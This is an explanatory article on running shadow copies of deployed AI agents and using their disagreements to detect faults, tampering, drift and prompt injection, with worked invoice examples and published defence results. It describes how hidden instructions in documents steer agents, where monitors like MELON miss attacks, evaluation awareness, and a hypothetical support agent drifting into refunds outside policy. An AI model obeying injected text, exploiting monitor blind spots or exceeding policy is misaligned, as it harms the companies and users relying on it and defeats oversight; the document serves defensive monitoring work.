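# Shadow replicas of deployed AI agents: using disagreement between copies as a monitoring signal

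## What a shadow replica is and what a disagreement means

A shadow replica is a copy of a deployed AI agent. It receives the same inputs as the deployed agent, which does the real work, but its own actions take no effect. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can search records, change them or send messages as well as write text. Operators run the replica in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real accounts and customers, and look for differences between the two runs that might reveal a fault, tampering or misbehaviour.

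Engineers already use much the same arrangement to test new software. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers "shadow tests" that send a copy of live requests in real time to a new version of a machine-learning system, so that customers can evaluate it before putting it into production. A replica that serves as a monitor is instead used to check the deployed agent, for as long as that agent is in use.

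### How a deployed agent works

An agent is built around a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. The weights normally stay the same from one request to the next, while the input text changes.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model returns a message with no tool request.

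The prompt therefore grows as the work goes on. Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit describes a short session in which an agent runs a set of software tests, gets three failures, opens two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success. By the last step, the prompt holds every earlier command and result. When the prompt nears the model's size limit, the program replaces the older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may be lost. Many agents also have a memory, meaning notes or files that persist between sessions and re-enter the prompt later.

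Chance enters when the model generates tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program draws one, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the program always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that even at zero, commercial services give varying answers to the same question, because the arithmetic for one request depends slightly on how many others the server is handling.

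He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the loop down formally. At step $t$ the context $H_t$ consists of the user's task and all the actions and tool results so far. The next action is a draw from the model's policy $\pi$, its rule for turning contexts into probabilities:

$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

The program carries out any tool calls in $A_t$ and includes their results in $H_{t+1}$. The trace of the run is the ordered record of these steps, from the first tool call to the final answer.

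### One shadow run

In an invented example, a company's agent handles 10,000 supplier invoices a day. It can approve, query or reject each one. Approval releases the payment, a query sends the supplier a question, and a rejection sends the invoice back.

An invoice for 40 office chairs arrives, and a small program passes it to both the deployed agent and the replica. The deployed agent looks up the purchase order and the delivery record, finds 40 chairs in both, and approves the payment, which is then sent. The replica has the same instructions and its lookups return the same records, but its approval goes to a stand-in for the payment tool, which logs the call and returns an ordinary confirmation without paying anyone. A comparison program then records whether the two traces differ.

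Whether the replica and the deployed agent diverge depends on what the program compares. Suppose both approve an invoice, but the replica reads the delivery record before the purchase order and the deployed agent reads them in the opposite order. Comparing whole traces shows a difference, but comparing final decisions does not. A divergence is therefore always relative to a stated method of comparison. The invoice example uses the simplest method, which is to compare final decisions.

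### What a divergence shows

In He and colleagues' notation, two copies can diverge at a given step for only three reasons. The policy $\pi$ may differ because someone has changed the weights or the sampling settings. The context $H_t$ may differ because an instruction, a stored memory or a tool result reached only one copy. Or the copies may have sampled different actions from the same policy and context. In all three cases, an outside observer sees only that one copy approved and the other queried. Once the copies have acted differently, their contexts also differ, so any later divergence in the same run may be only a consequence of the first.

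Chance alone can produce a great deal of divergence if the comparison is strict. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) ran three demonstration applications 25 times each. One produced 22 distinct traces, and the other two produced 25 each. Differences like these, which arise when nothing is wrong, are called benign divergence.

To find the cause of a disagreement, an operator has to re-run the agent with only one thing changed. AttriGuard does this to defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard re-runs that step on the same history, but with the tool results rewritten to remove anything that reads like a command. If the call disappears, the outside text probably caused it. This inference works because the rewriting is the only intended difference between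 the two runs, whereas with an ordinary shadow replica the operator doesn't know which difference caused the disagreement.

A divergence also doesn't show which run was wrong. Each invoice falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the copies agree and whether the deployed agent was right. The company and the counts below are invented.

| | Deployed agent right | Deployed agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
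| **Copies agree** | 9,500 invoices. Both approve a genuine bill. | 120 invoices. Both approve a bill that the company has already paid. |
| **Copies disagree** | 260 invoices. The deployed agent approves a genuine bill and the replica queries it. | 120 invoices. The deployed agent approves a bill already paid and the replica queries it. |

The comparison program reports only the row totals, 9,620 agreements and 380 divergences. A clerk who checked all 380 divergences would find that the deployed agent had erred in 120 of them, just under a third, and the replica in the other 260. The clerk would not check the 120 invoices that both copies paid twice, which account for half of the deployed agent's errors that day. A failure that affects both copies on the same input is a common-mode failure, and comparison cannot reveal it. With three possible decisions, both copies can also be wrong in different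 ways, such as when the deployed agent approves a bill it should have rejected and the replica queries it.

The row totals give a lower bound on errors. If every invoice has one correct decision, each divergence includes at least one wrong run, so the two copies together made at least 380 errors and one of them made at least 190. The totals do not show which copy that was, and they give no useful upper bound, since both copies could be wrong in any number of the 9,620 agreements.

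Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, provides figures for the four cases, although the study aimed to find a cheaper substitute for a production model, not to monitor it. The production agent decides, yes or no, whether to offer a home-care shift to a given caregiver. Wang trained a smaller model on about 11,600 of the agent's recorded decisions, ran it offline on 880 others and found 77 disagreements. A professional scheduler, who did not know which model gave which answer, sided with the smaller model in 48 and with the production agent in 29. The scheduler also judged a sample of 115 agreements. The resulting accuracy estimates were 88.8% for the smaller model and 86.6% for the production agent, which means that both were wrong in about 70 of the 803 agreements. The production agent therefore made roughly 118 errors, and the comparison exposed 48 of them. These error counts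 depend on one scheduler's judgement, and a model trained to imitate an agent probably shares more of its mistakes than another copy would.

Trusting the smaller model whenever it disagreed with the production agent would have raised overall accuracy, but it would also have meant approving more of the caregivers whom the scheduler would have turned down. The smaller model approved 27.3% of them, compared with 19.9% for the production agent.

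Wang's data also show how easily one can misread the cause of a divergence. When re-run on 150 of its own recorded prompts, the production model repeated its recorded answer only 72.7% of the time. Something besides random sampling almost certainly contributed to this. If the likelier of two answers has probability $m$, two independent draws agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. Setting that to 0.727 gives $m \approx 0.84$, so if sampling were the only cause, no fixed set of answers could match the record more than about 84% of the time. (If $m$ varies from question to question, the limit is lower.) The smaller model matched the record 91.3% of the time, which exceeds even the 88% limit calculated from the top of Wang's confidence interval for self-agreement, 79%. One possible additional cause is that Wang had dropped recorded rejections that cited no hard conflict, so the remaining answers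 were not a fair sample of what the model produces.

A single divergence also can't show drift, a change over time in how the deployed agent behaves on comparable inputs. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, describe an imaginary customer-support agent that handles thousands of complaints and gradually starts to offer refunds and goodwill gestures outside company policy. They attribute this kind of drift to the agent's continuing interaction with its surroundings, not to a change in its training data. The invoice agent would have drifted if it queried small overcharges in March and approved them in June. To detect this, the company needs comparable invoices from both months, or a replica kept as the agent was in March. A replica that reads the same growing memory as the agent may drift in the same way.

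### Gradual release, transcript monitors and voting

Companies often release a new version of a system gradually, giving it to a few users first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes shadow mode, in which the new system only logs what it would have done, from a live A/B test, which sends some real users to it. In the invoice company, a gradual release might give 100 of the day's 10,000 invoices to a new version. The suppliers who sent those invoices would bear its mistakes. Each invoice would also get only one decision, so the company would be comparing two groups of invoices instead of two decisions on the same invoice. But it would learn how suppliers respond to what the new version does, which a replica cannot show.

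The two practices are often used one after the other. For high-risk clinical uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the model beside the existing workflow and recording its output without acting on it. Where a feature directly influences what users do, it suggests a limited rollout with stopping rules set in advance. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) gives similar advice to small companies, and lists reports on problem invoices as a good pilot project and autonomous payment as a use to avoid. Both papers compare the silent system with the existing process, often a human one, rather than with another copy of the same agent.

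A transcript monitor is a second model that reads what the agent did and judges it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) gives two examples: AlignmentCheck, which audits an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that someone has hijacked its goal, and Task Shield, which checks that each tool call serves the user's request. A monitor needs only the record of a run. *DriftNet* (2026) points out that it can therefore work on any agent with logged tool calls, even after the run has ended, whereas defences that replay the agent need control of it while it runs. Monitors and replicas also miss different problems. If the deployed agent approves a bill without checking whether the company has already paid it, the transcript may look normal, but a replica that does check will diverge. If neither copy checks, the replica won't help, but a monitor with a rule about duplicate payments still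 might.

In voting, several models answer the same question, or one model answers it several times, and a program adopts the most common answer, which determines what happens to the invoice. With a shadow replica, the deployed agent's decision stands even when the replica disagrees, and the disagreement serves as a monitoring signal. Two copies could not settle a disagreement by voting, since neither answer would have a majority.

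### Published trials

Nobody appears to have published a trial of a full shadow-replica monitor on a production agent. Human evaluation is still the usual check. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 74% of production agents depend mainly on it, based on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners.

AttriGuard is the closest method to a shadow replica that has been tested. In trials with four language models on two sets of benchmark tasks, it stopped every standard attack, but it reduced the agents' success on ordinary tasks by about 3% and roughly doubled the number of tokens they used. Attackers who knew the defence and could adapt to it succeeded 6.6% of the time against one of the models, Gemini 2.5. These are good results for a comparison between two runs of the same agent, but they cover only one kind of fault and come from benchmarks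 rather than live work.

Others have proposed methods closer to the full one but haven't tried them. Biswas and colleagues suggest starting a mirrored agent in a sandbox once monitoring suggests drift, then giving it unfamiliar cases. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) recommend "shadow executions" with realistic tools and irreversible actions blocked. Testers would compare the traces with those from standard tests. Their concern comes from malicious software that behaves well when it detects an analyst's sandbox. A language model's corresponding ability to recognise or suspect a test is called evaluation awareness.

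The closest production trial tested a different kind of monitor. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, built an observer that reads an agent system's output for errors disguised as plausible text. Wu first ran it in shadow mode, where its verdicts triggered no alerts. The first run produced a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed, and the 26-day test window that followed was clean. Wu then turned on alerts, and the observer raised none in 12 days. That could mean that the system made no such errors or that the observer missed them. Wu reported the observer's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, as undefined, following a rule set in advance for silent periods.

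## Which copy exposes which fault

A replica can expose a fault only in a part it does not share with the deployed agent. Suppose the invoice company's instructions should tell the agent to query any bill above $5,000, but someone mistypes the limit as $50,000. A replica with the same instructions applies the same wrong limit, so the two copies agree even on the bills they wrongly fail to query. A replica that still has last month's instructions, with the correct limit, disagrees on the first $20,000 bill.

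Random sampling complicates the rule, because even an otherwise identical copy makes its own random draws. Suppose the agent gets a particular invoice wrong with probability $q$, and only two decisions are plausible. When the deployed agent errs on that invoice, an exact copy disagrees with it with probability $1-q$. The copy therefore disagrees 95% of the time if the agent rarely makes the error ($q = 0.05$), but only 5% of the time if the agent nearly always makes it ($q = 0.95$). This makes re-running an identical agent a good way to detect occasional errors but a poor way to detect consistent ones.

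The fault must also change what the agent does on inputs it receives. If an attacker plants a false note about one supplier in the agent's memory, no comparison will reveal it until that supplier sends a bill. The change must also be large enough to stand out from baseline disagreement, the rate at which two fault-free copies diverge.

The table lists four copies an operator can make from one family of models. A replica built from a different developer's model shares less with the deployed agent than any of these four.

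| Copy | What it shares with the deployed agent | What a divergence points to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy on separate, trusted servers | Weights, instructions, memory and inputs | Faults or tampering on the deployed agent's servers | Settled mistakes of the model, and errors in the instructions, memory or inputs |
| Same model with fresh memory | Weights, servers, instructions and current inputs | Stored notes that change the agent's decisions, for better or worse | Faults outside memory |
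| Pinned earlier version | Inputs, and whatever has not changed since the pinned date | Any change since that date, including improvements | Faults that the earlier version already had |
| Copy with one input changed | Everything except that input | An action that depends on that input | Faults that have nothing to do with that input |

Each copy differs from the deployed agent in one respect, so the cause of a disagreement is easier to find. Running all four copies on every invoice would cost about as much as running four more agents. For faults that last for days, the company could instead run each copy on a quarter of the invoices, for roughly the cost of one full replica. A copy meant to stop harmful actions before they happen has to run on every invoice.

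### An exact copy on separate servers

An exact copy on other servers can expose faults in serving, the process that turns weights and a prompt into tokens. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's account of three such faults, overlapping bugs that worsened its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025.

The earliest fault was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts. McAllister (2025) reports in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* that the error initially affected 0.8% of requests for the model. A load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

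On 25 August, a misconfiguration made servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally give a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

In the same week, new code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. The servers then sometimes excluded the most likely token from consideration. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

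Whether an exact copy could have caught these bugs depends first on where it ran. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and McAllister reports that the corruption and compiler bugs did not affect those services. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. If a customer's agent called Anthropic directly, a replica on either cloud service would have been almost free of the bugs throughout. A replica that also called Anthropic directly could have run on the same faulty servers as the agent.

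The corruption bug would have been the easiest to catch with a clean copy, provided that the comparison included the text. A program that compares only approvals, queries and rejections would miss a stray Thai word in a message to a supplier. A test for unexpected characters can catch this fault without a replica, and Anthropic has since added one to its release process.

The compiler bug would have been harder to catch because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on unrelated factors such as which operations ran before it. An operator comparing final decisions might have seen a small rise in disagreement that looked like ordinary sampling variation. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite the incident as a reason to check individual tokens against a trusted copy that uses the same random seed.

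Whether the divergence count would have revealed the routing error depends on the error's rate. If a normal day has 380 divergences in 10,000 invoices, as at the invoice company, chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 19. If a misrouted invoice diverges 10% of the time instead of 3.8%, the error at its initial rate would affect 80 invoices a day and add about 5 divergences, too few to notice. If the peak rate lasted all day, the error would affect 1,600 invoices and add about 99 divergences, more than five standard deviations.

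The real error stayed at the low rate for over three weeks before it grew. But once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so a comparison grouped by conversation might have revealed the fault earlier than a daily total would.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. A customer comparing two copies on its own traffic wouldn't face that restriction.

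The same arrangement can reveal tampering, such as an intruder altering the deployed model or a provider substituting a cheaper one. It can also reveal poor serving by outside companies. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of vendors that serve Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Some vendors' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference copy, based on rough statistics about how the model called tools. Those figures alone don't show whether the vendors had lowered quality to save money or made mistakes.

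An exact copy offers no protection against common-mode failures, such as the one that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry report, states that the units had identical hardware and software.

About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, the software in each unit tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had carried the software over from Ariane 4 almost unchanged, but Ariane 5 had much higher horizontal velocities early in its flight, so the number was too large. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed one 72-millisecond cycle later. The main computer then treated the active unit's error output as flight data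 and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

Lions attributes the decision to shut down a unit after any error to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. A duplicate works well against those because a broken part in one unit leaves the other intact. The overflow was a design error present in both units. Comparing them in flight would have given less than a tenth of a second of warning and pointed to the standby unit, which stopped first. The inquiry concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's own trajectory would have exposed the fault. Similarly, an operator can test an agent on new kinds of cases with known answers.

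### The same model with fresh memory

A replica with an empty memory shares the deployed agent's weights, instructions and current input. If the two copies keep disagreeing about the same kind of invoice, the likely cause is something the deployed agent has stored in its memory. Suppose the agent noted in March that a manager had accepted one supplier's small overcharge, and by June it applies that note to every supplier. The deployed agent then approves overcharges that the replica queries. A note planted by an attacker would produce the same kind of disagreement.

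Memory is meant to change an agent's behaviour, so a replica with empty memory will disagree with the deployed agent even when nothing is wrong. For example, if the deployed agent has learned that one supplier always lists freight on a separate line, it will correctly approve invoices that the replica queries. These harmless disagreements become more common as the memory becomes more useful.

An operator can reduce this problem by giving the replica an older memory instead of none. Biswas and colleagues propose saving an agent's accumulated state at intervals as versioned snapshots, so that operators can replay parts of its history and see how a habit arose. A replica with last month's snapshot would have the information about the freight charges and lack only the most recent notes. It would also contain any false note planted before the snapshot, so the company would need to keep snapshots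 from several dates. Biswas and colleagues present an architecture but no experiments, so their work doesn't show how much divergence an agent's memory would normally cause.

A fault in stored history affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change released on 26 March that should have deleted old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug caused the deletion to repeat at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

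A replica with an empty memory would have been little help, because it too would have lacked the earlier reasoning. An exact copy running the same release of Claude Code and left idle for the same hour would also have deleted its reasoning. A copy that rebuilt the full history from a separate log would have been the most likely to expose the fault, but it would have diverged from the deployed agent only in sessions that had been idle. An operator who worries about lost memory as well as bad memory therefore needs a record that the agent's own software does not manage.

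### A pinned earlier version

A pinned replica stays at a fixed earlier version while the deployed agent is updated. It mainly exposes silent updates, which are changes a provider makes without telling its customers. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who felt deceived when Anthropic changed Claude Code's system prompt, the product's standing instructions, after publishing benchmarks based on an older one. Users on Reddit also reported that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only detailed logs showed this. One worried about automated workflows, since a person working interactively can notice a drop in quality and adjust.

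The pin has to cover the whole agent. Besides the memory bug, Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude Code to two other changes. On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, which it announced in the product and reversed on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100, then withdrew it four days later. Neither change affected customers who called the models directly. If a company had pinned only the model's name and let Claude Code update itself, both changes would have reached the replica as well.

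A pinned replica flags good changes along with bad ones. Anthropic released the word limits on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. A replica pinned to the previous model and instructions might have begun to diverge more often that day because of both the intended upgrade and the harmful word limits. To separate their effects, the company would have needed another copy with the new model and the old instructions.

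Anthropic did something similar after the complaints. Its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both the old model and the new one, though weeks of testing before the release had shown no decline.

Pinning a replica to one model version does not pin the servers that run it, which can still change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident record of the previous year's bugs, lists the much older Opus 3 among the affected models. A customer using an Opus 3 replica as a stable reference could have seen its output get worse. Pinning also works only while the provider still offers the old version.

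The company must also decide how long to keep each pinned replica. As approved changes to the deployed agent accumulate, most of its divergences from an old replica become intended ones. Replacing the replica often avoids this but hides slow drift. If the share of small overcharges that the agent approves rises by one percentage point a month, a replica replaced every month never shows a gap of more than one point, while one kept for a year would show a gap of twelve. The company could keep one of each, using the recent replica to catch sudden changes and the old one to measure gradual drift.

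### A copy with one input changed

AttriGuard deliberately changes one input by removing commands from the tool results. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a defence against prompt injection, instead hides the user's task and raises an alarm when the two runs agree.

The reasoning behind MELON starts from what an agent's next action normally depends on. An agent checking an invoice behaves differently from one translating it, even when both read the same document. If a command hidden in the document has taken control, the user's task matters much less, and the agent will tend to obey the command whatever the user asked for. With $T$ for the user's task, $A_{1:t}$ for the agent's actions so far and $O_{1:t}$ for the tool results, Zhu and colleagues express a successful attack as

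$$P(A_{t+1} \mid T, A_{1:t}, O_{1:t}) \approx P(A_{t+1} \mid O_{1:t})$$

MELON tests for this at each step, before the agent's proposed tool calls take effect:

1. It gathers all the tool results so far into one block of text and leaves out the user's task and the agent's earlier actions.
2. It gives that block to a second run of the same model with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it.
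3. It saves any tool calls that the masked run proposes and keeps them for later steps. The deployed agent may finish some of the user's work before it turns to the injected command, whereas the masked run goes straight to it.
4. It turns each call into a short description and then into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares the deployed agent's new calls with all the saved ones.
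5. If any pair is similar enough, it stops the agent.

For a new call $c$ and a saved call $k$, with vectors $\phi(c)$ and $\phi(k)$, the alarm condition is

$$\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(k)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(k)|} > 0.8$$

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden line telling the reader to approve every open bill from the same supplier. If the deployed agent proposes those approvals, and so does the masked run, which has only been asked to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it, then the invoice text is probably steering the agent. On a harmless document, the masked run should produce a summary and no tool calls, so the deployed agent's calls would have nothing to match.

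Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. The table shows results averaged over four styles of attack.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with MELON | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with MELON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% and 0.24% | 80.41% and 68.04% |
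| o3-mini | 15.78% and 0.95% | 57.73% and 50.52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.50% and 1.27% | 74.88% and 63.92% |

The protection is strong, but the agent completes noticeably fewer of its ordinary tasks, and the number of model calls about doubles. On GPT-4o, adding a defence that repeats the user's request to the agent reversed much of the drop in completed tasks. The agent then completed 76.29% of ordinary tasks, and 0.32% of attacks succeeded.

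On GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 ordinary tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that such requests are themselves security risks. That is reasonable for a public web page, but it would be awkward for the invoice company. An invoice is a request for payment, so a masked run might propose approving a legitimate one, match the deployed agent and trigger a false alarm. The agent completed 12 fewer ordinary tasks with MELON than without it, so at least three failed for some reason other than false alarms.

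MELON can also miss attacks. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 that had escaped detection, and 48 of them worked through the agent's written answer, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it had nothing to match in those cases. Comparing the text as well raised the success rate of the most effective attack on GPT-4o from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the two runs often made the same harmful call with different words around it.

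The full title of the paper calls the defence "provable", which refers to an extended version with many masked runs. If $n$ runs with different neutral tasks vote, and their average similarity score on harmless actions is $\mu$, below the alarm threshold $\theta$, the chance of a false alarm is at most

$$e^{-2n(\theta-\mu)^2}$$

With 100 runs, $\mu = 0.3$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the bound is about 0.0003. It requires the runs to err independently, but they all use the same model and read the same tool results. When a user asks the agent to work through a to-do list, most of the masked runs may also follow the list. Adding more runs would then confirm the false alarm instead of correcting it.

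*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies both the user's request and the tool results. The system saves the agent's state whenever new tool results enter its context, then re-runs the next step from there under up to four conditions. The request is either the user's own or a neutral probe that looks for commands in the text. The tool results are either the originals or a version without the passages that the probe identified as commands. None of the tool calls in these re-runs takes effect.

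The main test keeps the user's request and removes the suspect passages. If the deployed agent's proposed action disappears, it depended on those passages. To raise an alarm, AgentSentry also requires the probe to have produced an action of its own that disappears when the passages are removed. The reported tests used only one rerun per condition and treated any change as meaningful, so without this second requirement, ordinary randomness alone could trigger an alarm.

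Some attacks plant a command that takes effect several steps later. AgentSentry therefore also looks for a trend over three successive points and checks whether a new action matches a command it found earlier. After an alarm, it removes the suspect passages and lets the agent continue, whereas MELON ends the run.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on a newer release of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases. They recorded no successful attacks on any of three models, and false alarms on 2.06% to 5.15% of ordinary tasks. The GPT-4o agent completed 76.29% of ordinary tasks with AgentSentry and 78.35% without it. If each model faced all 949 cases, the results are consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark.

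Zhang and colleagues also re-tested the earlier defences and got worse results than the original papers reported. On GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on 23.71% of ordinary tasks, compared with 9.28% in its own paper. AttriGuard, which had stopped every standard attack in its developers' trials, let through 4.15%. The newer benchmark and differences in how each team set up its rivals' methods may each explain part of the gap. In each case the lower error rate comes from the team that built the defence, so an operator should measure false alarms on its own traffic before relying on any of these figures.

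## Using a replica built from a different model

The copies described so far all come from one family of models, so they tend to make the same consistent mistakes. If the invoice agent's model misreads credit notes as bills, a replica that runs on another developer's model might not. Decades ago, engineers studied whether separately built versions of ordinary software make different mistakes. The best evidence comes from their experiments and from benchmark tests of language models, and none of it comes from a replica running beside a deployed agent.

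### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The versions run together on the same inputs, and if their outputs differ, at least one version is wrong. The system then usually adopts the majority's output if there are three or more versions, but if there are only two, it takes some safe action.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two such pairs. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a delay and the crew relied on backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red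 whenever their outputs differed.

A pair that stops on any disagreement can be safer than three versions that vote. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) supposes that half of all versions contain the same fault. A random pair then includes at least one version without the fault 75% of the time, while a random group of three has a majority without it 50% of the time.

This depends on the versions failing on different inputs. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. If they always fail on the same inputs, every failure is a common-mode failure.

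Knight and Leveson tested for independence with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

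The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The choice of partner made a large difference. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs where version 8, from Virginia, failed. If version 20 had been version 8's replica, comparing their outputs would have revealed version 8's errors only where the two produced different wrong outputs. Version 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 inputs but on none of those 323, so a comparison with it would have revealed all of version 8's errors.

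Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles.

Proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, partly because it used students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misdescribing their work. Bishop argues that the launch specification combines many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition stays hidden whenever another already settles the result. Errors in every version therefore tend to show up on the same inputs, which may make this problem something of a worst case. But problems with little of this masking also produced shared failures. In a later NASA experiment, the failure rate for groups of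 three versions was only four times lower than for single versions.

Bishop also reports that in several early experiments the specification was the main cause of shared faults. The equivalent for an agent is its standing instructions. A plain error in these, like the mistyped spending limit, misleads any model. If the instructions are ambiguous, two different models may interpret them differently, and their disagreement would reveal the ambiguity. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of a reactor-protection program, and the only remaining faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of those faults appeared in only one version, and two appeared in two versions.

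### Why separately written versions fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that versions of a program can fail together even if their programmers work in complete isolation, as long as some inputs are harder than others.

Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. Pick two programs at random. On that one input, their failures are independent, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. In use, the inputs vary, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of $\theta(x)^2$ over all inputs:

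$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2]$$

The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. With $\mu = E[\theta]$ for the average failure rate of a single version, this gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Independence predicts $\mu^2$ alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rarely true of real work.

Suppose two versions each fail half the time on the same 1% of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each has an average failure rate of 0.5%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs. They actually both fail on 1% × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is 100 times as many. For a monitor, the more useful number is the share of one version's failures that the other repeats. Here it is 0.25% divided by 0.5%, or one half, rather than the one in 200 expected if failures were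 independent.

Assuming that versions fail independently can make a reliability forecast much too optimistic. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a designer who made this assumption would expect five voting versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but it would take seventeen.

The same algebra applies to two runs of one language model, with $\theta(x)$ as the chance that the model errs on input $x$. A different model has its own pattern of difficulty. With $A$ for the deployed agent's model and $B$ for the replica's, and sampling in the two runs independent,

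$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mu_A\mu_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive when both models find the same inputs hard. Bishop credits Littlewood and Miller with pointing out that it can also be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than independence predicts. In the example above, a second model that failed only on a different 1% of inputs would never fail together with the first, while one that failed on the same 1% with the same probability would be no better than a second run of the first model. Measurement is needed to tell which case two real models resemble.

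### Programs written by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the launch-interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex. The systems ran 23 models between them and wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

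Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of the 121, the two programs came from different agent systems.

One mistake recurred across languages and developers. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the first circle is much larger than the second.

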